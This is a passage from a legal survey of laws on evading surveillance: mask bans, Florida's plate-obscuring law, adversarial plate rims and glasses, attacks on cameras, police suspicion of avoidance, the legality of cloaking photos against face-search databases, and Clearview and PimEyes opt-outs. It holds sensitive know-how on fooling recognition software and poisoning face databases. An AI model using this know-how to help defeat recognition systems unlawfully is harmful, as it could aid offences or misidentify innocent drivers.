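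She could argue that legislators were thinking of witnesses and victims, not software. She could add that if she would lower the scarf for any officer who asked, she is avoiding a mass search, not escaping responsibility. American courts, like English ones, also tend to resolve real doubt about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. But a court could easily accept all this and still convict her, because she still meant to remain unidentified until an officer asked.

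The other elements of the offence protect her more reliably. In Georgia, a woman in a scarf on a busy shopping street gives nobody reason to fear violence, so her wish to avoid cameras isn't enough to convict her. In Nassau, she probably isn't committing the offence while she is alone. She could also rely on the exception for the wearer's safety if she is hiding from a violent former partner who might upload a stranger's photograph of her to a face search engine. That exception isn't limited to physical hazards such as dust, though a court might interpret it as if it were.

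Intent is also hard to prove unless the wearer explains it. Saying "I don't want the cameras to know who I am" would come close to admitting the offence in Nassau, whereas Roa's answer about solidarity gave a different motive. A receipt for a product that promises to defeat face recognition could also be evidence. People often have two reasons for wearing a mask, such as asthma and a dislike of surveillance. Someone with both should still have a defence in Nassau, because the health exception doesn't require health to be the only reason.

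A dispute over a disguise that fools only software would be less about motive. Someone who buys glasses with an adversarial pattern plainly wants to avoid identification, but it is doubtful, as it is under the British Act, that the glasses hide the face. A Nassau prosecutor would also have to show that the glasses are a mask or facial covering.

### New York State, recent changes and masked officers

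New York repealed its 1845 law in 2020, when the state was telling people to wear masks against Covid. Covering the face is legal in most of the state, even to avoid cameras. NYCLU's guide lists the exceptions in 2024 as Nassau County and the village of Ballston Spa, which restricts masks at demonstrations and parades. In 2025 the state created a narrower offence of using a mask to hide one's identity while committing or fleeing from a serious enough crime.

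Schneid describes a different compromise in North Carolina. Since 2024, people there have been allowed to wear medical masks in public to prevent the spread of disease, but police and property owners can ask them to remove the masks to check their identity. Anyone who commits another crime while masked also faces a heavier punishment. In June 2025, President Trump declared on social media that masks would no longer be allowed at protests, but the declaration did not itself make wearing one a crime.

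Several states have instead tried to stop police from wearing masks, mainly because of masked immigration agents, whose faces activists had tried to reconstruct with AI. New York's ban took effect on 26 June 2026 and conflicted with an executive order in Nassau, as Ostadan (2026) reports in *Blakeman and Hochul are going head-to-head over ICE. Here's why*. On 3 August a federal judge stopped the state from enforcing it against federal immigration agents, according to Kovac (2026) in *Federal judge rules against NYS mask ban for ICE agents*. *N.Y. can’t ban federal agents from wearing face coverings, judge rules* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the judge found the ban probably violated the supremacy clause, under which federal law overrides state law. Federal immigration agents can therefore still lawfully cover their faces in Nassau, where residents may be prosecuted for hiding their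 identity. Maryland's restrictions took effect on 1 October, and the Justice Department sued the state and two of its counties over them, according to Bash (2026) in *Justice Department sues Maryland and 2 counties over new law*.

### Kazakhstan's ban on clothing that impedes recognition

Kazakhstan's law comes closest to explicitly banning people from avoiding face recognition. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev signed it in June 2025 as an amendment to the crime prevention law. Khassenkhanova's *Kazakhstan bans face coverings in public places* translates it as a ban on wearing "clothing items in public places that impede facial recognition".

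The law makes exceptions for medical needs, work, civil defence, bad weather, and sports and cultural events, but not for religion. It covers the niqab and the burqa, though it doesn't mention particular garments. Tokayev had earlier said that national dress was much better than "face-concealing black robes". The official Muslim authority supported the ban, arguing that Islam doesn't require women to cover their faces. Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan have similar restrictions.

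Prosecutors don't have to prove intent to hide. A first violation brings a warning, and a second within a year brings a fine of about $77, according to Loginov's *Kazakhstan Enforces Ban On Face Coverings In Public Places*. By one Interior Ministry count, the authorities had held 1,179 people liable since the law took effect, or roughly six in every 100,000 inhabitants. The figure doesn't show how many wore niqabs, how many wore balaclavas, or whether any were trying to avoid a camera.

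The Blavatnik School of Government's *Kazakhstan* (2026), an Oxford University guide to AI in the country's criminal justice system, gives the ban's purpose as maximising the operability of Safe City, a national video monitoring system that includes face recognition. Kazakhstan had about 1.4 million surveillance cameras in late 2024, at least 19,000 of them with AI functions. Safe City reportedly helped police find and detain more than 500 wanted people in the year to June 2025, before the ban could have had any effect.

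The government's explanations don't establish that link. The Interior Ministry has described the aim as public safety. Biometric Update's *Kazakhstan bans face coverings that impede facial recognition in public* quotes Senator Nauryzbay Baikadamov as saying that the measure would prevent crime by "improving the ability to recognise faces". He might have meant recognition by police officers, cameras or both.

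### Recognition by people or by machines

The Russian version of the ban covers items of clothing "prepyatstvuyushchie raspoznavaniyu litsa", literally "hindering recognition of the face". This is less specific than the English term "facial recognition", which usually means software and makes the ban sound like a law about cameras.

The noun *raspoznavanie* gives some support to the reading that the law means recognition by machines. Russian speakers use it for speech, pattern and face recognition software, and would more often use *uznavanie* for recognising a friend in the street. But the related verb also means to make something out, such as a face in the dark, which requires no computer. The law also doesn't mention cameras, software or biometric data, though its drafters could easily have named them.

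The way police enforce the law supports the interpretation that recognition by people counts. An officer decides whether someone's face is covered by looking at her, and the Interior Ministry says the ban applies to any clothing that hides the face. If only recognition by machines counted, the officer would need to know how well Safe City's software recognises people wearing scarves.

The most natural reading is therefore that the ban covers clothing that would stop either a person or a camera from recognising a normally visible face. A niqab or balaclava is illegal on any reading, unless an exception applies. The choice of reading matters for items like the halo hat tested by Petrelli and colleagues, whose lamps hindered the software but left the face in view. Wearing it with the lamps on could be an offence if recognition by machines counts, but probably isn't if only recognition by people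 does.

### France, Switzerland and the Strasbourg ruling

France's law of October 2010 also applies in all public places, but it concerns hiding the face rather than recognition. It forbids people to wear "une tenue destinée à dissimuler son visage", an outfit intended to conceal the face. A court can impose a fine of up to €150, a citizenship course, or both. The law makes exceptions for health, work, sport, festivals and artistic events, and for cases where another law allows people to cover their faces, but not for avoiding cameras.

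A French Muslim woman who sometimes wore a niqab by choice challenged the ban at the European Court of Human Rights. She said she was willing to show her face for identity checks. In *S.A.S. v. France* (2014), the court found by 15 votes to 2 that the ban did not violate her rights to private life and religion.

The court rejected the public safety argument because it found that, without a general threat, France could meet its security needs by making people show their faces when there was a particular risk or a suspicion of fraud. It still upheld the ban because it accepted that the face plays an important role in social contact and that France could protect the conditions for "living together". The two dissenting judges thought this aim too vague to justify the restriction. The UN Human Rights Committee, whose findings don't bind France, concluded in 2018 that the same law had violated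 the religious freedom of two women.

The ruling is less useful to a government that wants to ban masks so that its cameras can recognize faces. Living together depends on people seeing one another's faces, which doesn't require software. A blanket ban to help the cameras would have to rest on public safety, the ground that failed in *S.A.S.* Kazakhstan is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, so its citizens can't make this argument against it in Strasbourg.

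Swiss voters narrowly approved a constitutional ban in 2021, and the law implementing it took effect on 1 January 2025. It forbids covering the face so that its features are unrecognisable, with a fine of up to 1,000 francs. Besides the usual exceptions for health, safety, weather, local customs and performances, people may cover their faces if they need to protect themselves while expressing an opinion or taking part in an assembly. The authorities must approve this in advance, and it must not endanger public order. An exile who fears her own government could therefore ask to protest in a mask in Zurich, which the British Act doesn't allow, though she might have to explain her fears to an official first.

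### Makeup, glasses and patterned clothing

Each ban's wording largely determines which disguises it covers. Courts haven't ruled on most of these questions, so the table gives the more likely reading. It includes New York's repealed law because its wording was much broader than that of the laws now in force.

| Law | Main wording | Face paint | Glasses with an adversarial pattern | Patterned shirt |
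|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York (repealed 2020) | Masked, or disguised by unusual attire or "facial alteration", in a group | Yes, if it disguised the wearer | Possibly | Possibly, if it disguised the wearer |
| Georgia | "Mask, hood, or device" hiding part of the face | Doubtful | Unlikely | No |
| Nassau County | "Mask or facial covering" that disguises the face or voice | Doubtful | Unlikely | No |
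| Kazakhstan | Clothing that hinders recognition of the face | No | Only if glasses count as clothing and machine recognition counts | No |
| France | Outfit intended to conceal the face | Unlikely | Unlikely | No |
| Switzerland | Covering the face so that its features are unrecognisable | Possibly, if heavy | Unlikely | No |

Nassau's legislators reused much of the old state law but left out "facial alteration", so a defendant in face paint could argue that they meant to exclude makeup from the ban. The prosecution could reply that a thick layer of paint is a covering in the plain sense of the word, but that argument is weak for a few stripes or chevrons.

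Kazakhstan's ban is worded broadly on recognition but covers only clothing. Paint that defeats Safe City would not break this law unless a court read "clothing" very broadly. Patterned shirts are clothing, but neither this ban nor the British one applies to them, because they leave the face bare.

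## Blocking cameras and plate readers, and being stopped for evasion

Mask laws rarely make clear whether hiding from software alone is an offence. Florida's number plate law is much clearer. It protects a camera's ability to record the plate as well as a person's ability to read it, so a driver can break the law even if every passer-by can read the plate.

Pedestrians have no similar duty to keep their faces readable. But attacking a camera is usually an ordinary crime, and merely avoiding one may draw police attention.

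### Florida's ban on obscuring plates

Florida's legislature passed HB 253 in 2025 by 36 votes to 0 in the Senate and 115 to 0 in the House, according to the Florida Senate's *2025 Summary of Legislation Passed* (2025). The law took effect on 1 October 2025.

Drivers may not attach material "onto or around" a plate if it makes any detail harder to read or detect, or interferes with "the ability to record" it. HB 253 raised the penalty for knowingly doing this from a traffic infraction to a misdemeanor. Marsey, a lawyer, notes in *Navigating Florida's License Plate Visibility Statutes*, a guide for police chiefs, that it had also been a crime until 2010.

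Another part created new offences involving a "license plate obscuring device". The Florida Legislature's *An act relating to offenses involving motor vehicles* (2025) defines this as a manual, electronic or mechanical device designed or adapted to go on a vehicle for any of these purposes:

- switching between two or more plates;
- flipping the plate so that its number is out of sight;
- covering the plate's main features, or making them harder to read, detect or see from an angle;
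- interfering with the ability to record those features.

| What the person does | Offence | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Knowingly attaches material that interferes with reading or recording the plate | Second-degree misdemeanor | 60 days in jail, $500 fine |
| Buys or possesses an obscuring device | Second-degree misdemeanor | 60 days in jail, $500 fine |
| Makes, sells, offers or distributes one | First-degree misdemeanor | A year in jail, $1,000 fine |
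| Uses one to help commit a crime, or to avoid detection or arrest for it | Third-degree felony | Five years in prison, $5,000 fine |

Buying a plate flipper can be a crime even if the driver never uses it. Wanting privacy is no defence, but the felony requires some other crime, so a driver who only wants to keep her journeys out of a police database risks misdemeanor charges rather than a felony.

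### The confusion over plate frames

The law protected "any feature or detail" on the plate, which seemed to make many ordinary drivers criminals. Car dealers and sports teams give out decorative frames that hide the slogan at the edge of the plate. Marsey quotes a Florida judge who guessed in 2020 that more than half the state's vehicles had a frame.

Florida police forces disagreed about how to treat license plate frames. News 6's *Florida license plate frame laws confusion forces state to clarify the rules* (2025) reports that police in Ocoee, near Orlando, told drivers they could get a citation if a frame hid even a small section of the plate. On 12 December 2025 the head of the state's motor vehicle department sent every police agency a memo, *Obscured License Plates* (Kerner, 2025). It allowed frames that leave the number and the registration sticker visible, as long as police can tell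 which state issued the plate. The Osprey Observer's *Florida clarifies license plate frame law after confusion* (2026) reports that at least one driver had been arrested before the memo, and that the arrest turned out to be invalid.

Officers also had a practical reason not to stop cars over plate frames. Marsey describes appeals in 1997 and 2019, under a related traffic law, in which police had stopped cars because a frame hid the county name or a slogan. The courts ruled the frames legal and threw out the evidence of other crimes that police found after the stops.

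The Florida Legislature then changed the wording with *SB 488* (2026), in force since 1 October 2026, which prohibits only interference with the plate number or the sticker. Frames and decorative borders are legal if they don't "obscure the visibility" of either.

### Patterns that confuse plate readers

The musician and engineer Benn Jordan has demonstrated a decal with small dots that leaves a plate readable to people. Carscoops' *A Legal Plate Sticker That Fools Police AI Cameras* (2025) reports that cameras still took legible pictures of the plate, but the software often failed to recognise it as a plate and logged nothing. The article gives no success rate.

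Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026), in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, printed a patterned rim that surrounds the plate without covering any of it, and measured its effect. They spent less than $100, and AI assistants wrote all the code. They computed the rim for one car, one plate and one free plate reader, and had access to the reader's internal values. They photographed the car with and without the rim from many positions, in sunlight, at dusk and at night.

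With the rim, correct readings fell by 49% overall and by 60% in full sun, but rose by 35% at night with a camera flash. A plate reflects a flash strongly, and the researchers think the rim then helped the software find the plate. This is a serious weakness because many plate cameras light the plate with infrared at night, and the researchers didn't test any of those. They also don't claim that the rim would work on another reader.

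A second rim, designed to make the software report a particular wrong number, worked in 13.8% of photographs. If that number belonged to someone else, police might stop the wrong car.

Jordan's decal is almost certainly illegal in Florida. Even if a defendant persuaded a court that the camera did record the plate, since the picture is legible, and that only the software failed, the dots probably interfere with the plate's "detectability", which the law also forbids. Carscoops relies on the ban on devices, but a prosecutor might prefer the rule on attached material, because it is easier to call a sticker "material" than a manual, electronic or mechanical device.

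The printed rim is a harder case. Kalidasu and Ganapathy argue that theirs is legal in Texas, where courts have objected to frames only when they cover the plate's text. In Florida it might fall under the exception for decorative borders, which depends on whether the number is visible, not on whether a camera can record it. However, the Florida House of Representatives' *Bill Analysis* (2026) describes permitted frames as interfering with the recording of information *other than* the number and sticker. The analysis is not an official statement of legislative intent, and a court would start with the words of the law. Still, a driver with a patterned rim would be relying on an exception that legislators wrote for car dealers' and football teams' frames.

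The pattern on Bill Swearingen's Toyota covered the bodywork. A Florida prosecutor would therefore have to argue that paint or film on a door is material "around" the plate, or that the whole covering is a device for preventing cameras from recording the plate.

Florida agencies were removing plate readers from state roads in September, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *License plate readers and traffic cameras* (2026), so there are fewer cameras that such patterns could fool. The ban on interfering with recording applies whether or not a reader is there.

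### Why a face is not a number plate

Florida requires licence plates to be legible from 100 feet (about 30 metres), but no American mask law requires people to keep their faces recognisable from any distance. The reasons for the plate rule mostly don't apply to faces.

The state issues license plates so that other people can identify vehicles, and it requires drivers to display them on the road. Anyone who objects can choose not to drive. A plate identifies the vehicle rather than the driver, and the state can replace it if a stalker learns the number. A person's face is always with them, and they can't replace it. They may also cover it for religious or health reasons or to keep warm, so mask laws need exceptions that plate laws don't.

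Prosecutors can't extend a rule about plates to pedestrians by analogy, but a legislature could pass a law requiring people to keep their faces readable. Kazakhstan's ban on clothing that hinders recognition comes close. In the United States or Europe, such a law would face the same constitutional and human-rights challenges as mask bans.

### Damaging or dazzling a camera

Laws much older than face recognition cover most attacks on cameras. In England, spraying paint on a lens is criminal damage. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison, though magistrates handle minor cases and impose far lower sentences.

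The damage doesn't have to be permanent. In *Hardman v Chief Constable of Avon and Somerset* (1986), peace campaigners had painted human silhouettes on a pavement with water-soluble paint, expecting rain to wash them off. The court upheld their convictions because the council had spent money on cleaning. Washable paint on a lens would probably count as damage for the same reason. It is less clear whether a bag over the camera would, since somebody can lift it off at no cost.

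American states prosecute people who damage cameras under names such as vandalism, criminal mischief and destruction of property. In 2025 police in Suffolk, Virginia, arrested a man accused of destroying 13 of Flock's plate-reading cameras over about six months. He faced 13 counts of destroying property, and charges of theft and possessing burglary tools. Each camera can be a separate offence, so damaging several soon becomes a serious case.

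A laser can burn a camera's sensor, which is plainly damage. Damage is harder to prove if the laser only dazzles the camera for a few seconds. But in England it is also an offence to wilfully obstruct a police officer, and someone who shone a laser into the camera on a face recognition van could well be guilty of that. The penalty may be heavier if the beam misses the camera and hits a driver or an aircraft. Since 2018, anyone in the UK who dazzles or distracts a driver with a laser has faced up to five years in prison. US federal law sets the same maximum for aiming a laser pointer at an aircraft, such as a police helicopter.

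Lamps that light the wearer's own face, like those on Petrelli's halo hat, differ from a light aimed at a lens because they damage nothing. People generally have no duty to make themselves easy to photograph. The wearer's main legal risks are mask laws and police questioning about the lamps.

### Avoidance and suspicion in American law

Most people who dislike cameras cross the road, look down or pull up a scarf rather than tamper with the camera. In the United States, this behavior can contribute to the reasonable suspicion police need to stop someone briefly. Reasonable suspicion requires specific facts pointing to a crime, but much less evidence than an arrest.

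In *Privacy Protests* (2013), the law professor Elizabeth Joh describes people who pay in cash, buy prepaid phones or block their phones' signals because they object to government surveillance, not because they have committed a crime. She calls these acts privacy protests and argues that Fourth Amendment law barely distinguishes them from a criminal's attempts to escape detection.

American courts generally don't protect what people knowingly expose to the public, so anyone who wants to keep something private has to hide it. But the police tend to see hiding as a sign of guilt. A woman who covers her face on a street full of cameras is doing what the courts' reasoning seems to require, but covering her face may help an officer justify stopping her. Joh also thinks these small acts of resistance have social value as part of the argument over what privacy should mean.

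The obvious reply is that an officer can't see anyone's motive. He sees only that she noticed the camera and turned away, and wanted people do that too. How much this tells him depends on how many innocent people do the same. If *W* means that a passer-by is wanted and *A* that she avoids the camera, then

$$P(W\mid A)=\frac{P(A\mid W)\,P(W)}{P(A\mid W)\,P(W)+P(A\mid \text{not }W)\,P(\text{not }W)}$$

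Suppose 10 of 10,000 passers-by are wanted, and half of the wanted people and 1% of everyone else avoid the camera. Police would see about 105 people avoid it, and five of them, or roughly 5%, would be wanted. That is almost 50 times the rate in the whole crowd, so avoidance is evidence, but about 100 of the 105 are innocent. If 10% of innocent people avoided the camera, only about one avoider in 200 would be wanted. Avoidance therefore becomes less suspicious as more people object to being scanned.

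US court rulings roughly fit this reasoning, though the courts don't put numbers on it. In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), the Supreme Court upheld the stop of a man who ran when he saw police in a Chicago neighbourhood known for drug dealing. It treated evasive behaviour as a relevant factor, but relied on the combination of his headlong flight and the location. The court has also held that refusing to cooperate with police doesn't justify a stop on its own. In *Brown v. Texas* (1979), it ruled that officers couldn't stop a man merely because he looked suspicious in a bad area.

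No American court appears to have decided whether avoiding a face recognition camera is grounds for a stop. The closest cases involve drivers who legally turn off just before a police checkpoint, and the states disagree. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 1999 that such a turn alone did not justify a stop. North Carolina's held in 2000 that it could, when combined with other circumstances. Someone who takes a side street to avoid a camera is in a stronger position than either driver, because there is no duty to pass the camera. That position is weaker if the person sees the police, covers their face and runs.

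### Romford and the rules in Britain

The best-known British case dates from early 2019, when the Metropolitan Police were testing live face recognition in Romford, east London. A man covered his face and looked at the ground as he passed the camera. Officers followed him, stopped him and fined him £90.

The man fined in Biometric Update's *Covering your face to avoid facial recognition could result in fines* received a penalty notice for disorder, although the headline gives the impression that he was fined for hiding his face. The police said they issued the notice because he became aggressive and threatened officers after they stopped him. Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, saw the incident and said the police became "accusatory and aggressive" after he showed them identification. He then swore at them. The accounts differ over who started the argument, but in neither was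 covering his face the offence.

The stop itself is more worrying for people who want to avoid the cameras. According to signs at the site, anyone who declined a scan would "not necessarily be viewed as suspicious", yet the police later described the man as "acting suspiciously". He also showed an officer his identification, which someone who took another street would probably not have had to do.

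Current policy is more explicit about the right to avoid being scanned. The British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026), written for a trial at railway stations, requires commanders to tell their officers that they have no power to make anyone cooperate with a scan and that people can take reasonable alternative routes. Notices must stand just before the scanned area, and the camera mast is bright yellow. Refusing to give a name is not a crime in itself, and officers can't arrest someone solely because of an alert.

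Officers can still approach anyone and ask questions, and some officers at the cameras may be in plain clothes. In *Rice v Connolly* (1966), an English court held that people generally don't have to answer. To search someone, police normally need reasonable grounds to suspect that they are carrying items such as drugs, weapons or stolen goods, and a raised scarf is poor evidence of that. The rules change where police have used section 60AA or declared a protest zone.

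A ruling in April 2026 left these questions open. Carlo and Shaun Thompson, a community worker, had challenged the Metropolitan Police's policy on live facial recognition, arguing that it gave officers too much freedom to choose where to use the cameras and whom to look for. The High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026) records that they lost, and that the judges found the policy's rules clear enough. The software had matched Thompson to a picture of his brother, and officers threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. His experience shows that people who leave their faces uncovered can be stopped too.

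The case did not address whether police may stop someone for avoiding a camera. The judges also refused to consider expert reports on how much of London the cameras could cover, because the reports didn't help them decide whether the policy was lawful. That evidence may matter in a future case, since the right to walk another way is of little use if every convenient route has a camera. Page (2026) comments in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. Starkey (2026) reports in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that the claimants planned to appeal.

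Protection for people who avoid the cameras is also fragile because it comes largely from police policy. Norfolk and Suffolk Constabularies' *LFR Legal Mandate* acknowledges that no dedicated Act of Parliament governs police use of live facial recognition. A force could therefore drop a promise about alternative routes without Parliament's approval, although the general law on stops, searches and human rights would still apply.

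### Shops, venues and airports

Private owners can be stricter than the police about covered faces. A shop in England can ask a customer to uncover her face or leave, and if she does neither she becomes a trespasser. The same is broadly true in the United States. A concert hall can also make a visible face a condition of the ticket. In 2022 the company that owns Madison Square Garden in New York used face recognition to turn away lawyers whose firms were suing it. If a lawyer had worn a mask to get past the cameras, a guard could have asked her to take it off.

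A British shop that bans every face covering may discriminate unlawfully against a woman in a niqab or a customer who needs a medical mask, unless it can justify the rule. Customers who cover their faces only because they dislike face recognition don't normally have the same protection.

An airport traveller may be able to avoid the camera at an automatic gate by queuing for an officer, but the officer still has to compare her face with her passport. If she won't uncover her face, even in private, she is unlikely to fly.

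## The law on altered photos and on removal from face databases

People who alter their own photos before posting them are very probably acting legally in both the United States and Britain, since they change only their own pictures and, unlike someone who paints over a camera, don't damage another person's property. They take a real legal risk if they send false data directly into an organisation's computer or put an altered picture on a passport application.

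She can also ask face search companies to remove her photos from their databases. Unlike cloaking, removal still works when recognition models improve, because the company no longer has the photos. But Clearview AI offers request forms only to residents of a few American states, and regulators elsewhere have struggled to make the company comply.

### Whether cloaking is computer misuse

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, makes it a crime to knowingly transmit information and thereby intentionally cause "damage without authorization" to a computer. Damage includes "any impairment to the integrity or availability of data". This provision matters more for cloaking than the Act's better-known ban on unauthorised access, because a person can commit the offence without breaking into a computer.

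A prosecutor could argue that it covers an altered photo. The photo is information, the woman transmitted it, and she wanted Clearview's database to hold an embedding that doesn't match her face.

The argument is weak, though. She sent the photo to a social network that accepts edited pictures, and Clearview's software fetched it from there. The photo also changed nothing on Clearview's computers. The company holds an exact copy of what she posted, and its model processes that copy as designed. In computer security, data usually keep their integrity as long as nobody changes them without permission, even if they are false. *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) gives some support to this reading, because the Supreme Court described damage under the Act as technological harm, such as corrupted files. If any misleading information counted as damage, a man who gave a false age on a dating site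 might commit a crime when a data company copied his profile.

Legal scholars have mostly written about attacks on a company's own system. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking* (2018), an essay by specialists in machine learning, security and law, uses the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) to examine how adversarial methods change the nature of hacking. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and the CFAA*, Schneier (2020) reports a paper's warning that courts disagree on how to interpret the Act, which affects the legal risk of poisoning and other attacks. Much of that disagreement concerned unauthorised access, and *Van Buren* narrowed the Act on that point in 2021.

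A ruling about scraping also helps the woman. *The Liabilities of Robots.txt* (2025) describes a federal appeals court ruling that the Act did not apply to hiQ, a company that had scraped LinkedIn against LinkedIn's wishes. If the Act doesn't treat copying a public page as hacking, posting a photo that a scraper later copies seems unlikely to count as hacking the scraper.

British law is worded more broadly. Section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers anyone who knowingly does an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, and either intends to impair the reliability of data held on a computer or is reckless about doing so. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison. A false embedding plausibly makes a database less reliable, so the dispute would be over whether the woman did anything unauthorised to Clearview's computers.

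The most useful case is *DPP v Lennon* (2006), in which a teenager sent his former employer about five million emails. The High Court held that the owner of a mail server normally consents to receiving email, but not to messages sent to disrupt the system. By the same reasoning, a company that accepts uploads doesn't consent to uploads meant to corrupt its records. But Lennon sent his emails to the employer's server, whereas Clearview chooses which photos to collect without asking the people in them.

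In both countries, the safest course is therefore only to post altered pictures of oneself. Someone who submits thousands of invented faces through a company's upload form has a much weaker defence, because she chose the company and sent it the data. An employee who secretly adds false pictures to a police face database has almost no defence.

No prosecution or lawsuit over cloaking one's own photos appears to be publicly known. That is only mild reassurance, since few people use these tools and a company would have trouble showing a loss from one person's photos. In a set of university slides, *Data Poisoning as Resistance*, Schoettner (2026) found "not much information" on the legality of poisoning and cited a rule in the European Union's AI Act. That rule requires developers of high-risk systems to guard against such attacks, where appropriate, but doesn't forbid anyone to post an altered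 photo.

### Platform terms and passport photos

A social network can close an account that breaks its terms, but many networks offer filters that change a face far more visibly than Fawkes does. The decoy account that Shan and colleagues suggested is riskier, because many networks forbid accounts under invented identities. If the decoy account uses photos of a real stranger, that person may also have a claim against whoever posted them.

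Breaking a website's terms is not usually a crime in itself. *Web Scraping for Research* (2024) describes the *Sandvig* case, in which a federal court in Washington ruled that a researcher who merely broke a site's user contract was not criminally liable under the hacking law. The researchers wanted to create fake profiles, which are similar to decoy accounts, to test websites for discrimination.

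Gadget Review's *People Are Quietly Sabotaging AI Models From the Inside* says that artists who use Glaze before posting their work are probably violating AI companies' terms. This seems wrong for an artist who has never signed up with those companies, because a contract binds only people who have agreed to it.

Passport photos are different because the applicant vouches for the picture. British and American passport authorities reject digitally altered photos. Under US law, a knowingly false statement in a passport application can bring up to ten years in prison. A defendant could argue that a cloaked photo isn't false, since it still looks like her, but she would still have deliberately broken the photo rules. The photo might also make her fail the check at every automatic gate.

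Governments worry more about photos that blend two faces, because two people could then share one passport. In 2018 the German activist group Peng! obtained a passport using a photo that combined an activist's face with that of Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief. Since May 2025, German offices have generally required photos taken on the premises or sent by a photographer through a secure service, so applicants cannot alter them.

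### How to ask Clearview AI and PimEyes for removal

DeleteMe, which sells removal services, says in its *Clearview AI opt out guide* that Clearview's website has request forms for residents of California, Colorado, Connecticut, Illinois, Utah and Virginia. A resident opens the privacy requests page, finds her state and chooses a request, such as access to the data Clearview holds about her or deletion of it. California's form also lets her stop Clearview from selling or sharing her data.

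She then has to send a photo of her face, because the company has no other reliable way to find her. A journalist at the Virginia radio station WMRA (2024) uploaded a photo of a driver's licence, waited about three and a half weeks and left a voicemail before receiving the results. The journalist first asked only for access, though Virginians can request access and deletion together.

Illinois residents can opt out of Clearview AI's search results because of an ACLU lawsuit. The opt-out keeps their faces out of results even when police search, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *In big win, settlement ensures Clearview AI complies with groundbreaking Illinois biometric privacy law*. This is weaker than deletion because the company may still hold the photos.

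PimEyes asks for a selfie and a copy of an identity document with the personal details hidden. The Cook County State's Attorney's Office (2024), which prosecutes crimes in the Chicago area, found the company's instructions contradictory. It advised people not to reveal their names and to check that nothing in the background of the selfie could identify them.

In a September 2025 letter, Senator Blackburn's office objected that people have to hand over sensitive information to protect sensitive information. The objection is fair, but some identity check is necessary because otherwise a stalker could remove someone else's results to hide what he had posted. Slashdot's *PimEyes 'Made a Public Rolodex of Our Faces'. Should You Opt Out?* quotes a columnist who resented the opt-out process. But some privacy experts thought that opting out was worthwhile and that PimEyes probably needed the photo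 and proof of identity.

The opt-out can also miss many pictures. In 2022 PimEyes told one woman that it had removed her potential results, but a search some weeks later still found about 100, according to Biometric Update's *PimEyes owner insists on ethical use of facial recognition search site*. The owner, Giorgi Gobronidze, explained that the opt-out blocks only photos that closely resemble the one submitted. If *b*<sub>1</sub>, *b*<sub>2</sub> and so on are the photos she submits, such a system hides a stored photo *g* when

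$$\max_j\ \cos\big(f(b_j),f(g)\big)\ \ge\ \tau_{block}$$

Suppose the blocking threshold is 0.70 and a search returns anything above 0.60. A ten-year-old photo of her scores 0.48 against her new selfie, so it stays visible. A stranger who searches with another picture from the same period finds the old photo, because the two score 0.64 against each other. PimEyes therefore advises people to send several requests with different photos, and old ones are probably the most useful to add.

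### When the company scrapes a new photo

Deletion removes only the photos a company holds when it carries out the request. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog complained to California's regulators that Clearview collects images without checking whether the people in them have opted out. The group's *Take Action Against Clearview AI's Flagrant Violations of California Law* (2023) argues that Clearview therefore can't comply with the state's opt-out right, since it may scrape photos of the same person again the next week.

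Clearview could solve this by comparing each new photo with a list of people who have opted out, but it would then have to keep a picture or embedding of everyone on that list. Staying out of the results therefore requires letting the company keep some record of one's face. Someone who wants it to hold nothing about her has to repeat her request from time to time.

### Rights in Europe, Illinois and California

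The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the broadest rights. They can ask any company the law covers for access to their data, object to its use and demand its erasure, usually for free. The company normally has a month to reply. Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Both versions classify an embedding used to identify someone as especially sensitive data, so a company needs the person's explicit consent or one of a few other legal grounds to process it.

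The EU's AI Act adds a ban on using AI systems to create or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of the internet or security camera footage. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and since that August authorities have been able to fine violators up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. It closely fits Clearview's method, but it doesn't give people a right to have a particular photo deleted, so those who want their existing records erased still need to use the GDPR. Because the ban refers to creating or expanding a database, a company could argue that it may keep using one it has stopped expanding.

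Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, without proving that they lost money. In 2024, the state stopped damages from multiplying when a company scans the same person repeatedly. Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court has applied this limit to older cases too, and that lawyers expect the ruling to reduce settlements.

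California's main privacy law lets people delete only data that a company collected directly from them, so it doesn't cover the photos Clearview collects from websites. The state's Delete Act fills much of this gap by covering data brokers, companies that sell information about people they have no direct dealings with. The California Attorney General's *Data Broker Registration for Clearview AI, Inc* (2020) shows that Clearview registered as one. Since January 2026, Californians have been able to use a state website to send a single deletion request to all registered brokers. Brokers had to start processing these requests in August 2026. They must check at least every 45 days for new requests and for new data on people who have already made one.

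If a company keeps scraping photos of someone's face, she needs it to delete her data repeatedly. But the state website matches people by details such as name, email address and phone number, and a face search company may hold only a picture and a web address. A Californian who wants Clearview to find her record should therefore also use Clearview's own form. The law also exempts some publicly available information. That exemption doesn't cover biometric data collected without a person's knowledge, but a company could argue that it covers the photo itself.

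| Law | What it offers | Main weakness against face search companies | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU and UK versions) | Access, objection and erasure | Companies abroad may ignore orders | Regulators; individuals can also sue |
| EU AI Act | Ban on untargeted face scraping | No personal right to deletion | Regulators |
| Illinois biometric law | Consent before collection; fixed damages | Exempts government contractors | Individuals, by suing |
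| California privacy law and Delete Act | Access, deletion and opt-out; one request to all registered brokers | Central request contains no photo | State authorities; individuals can sue only over data breaches |

### Fines, appeals and the American settlement

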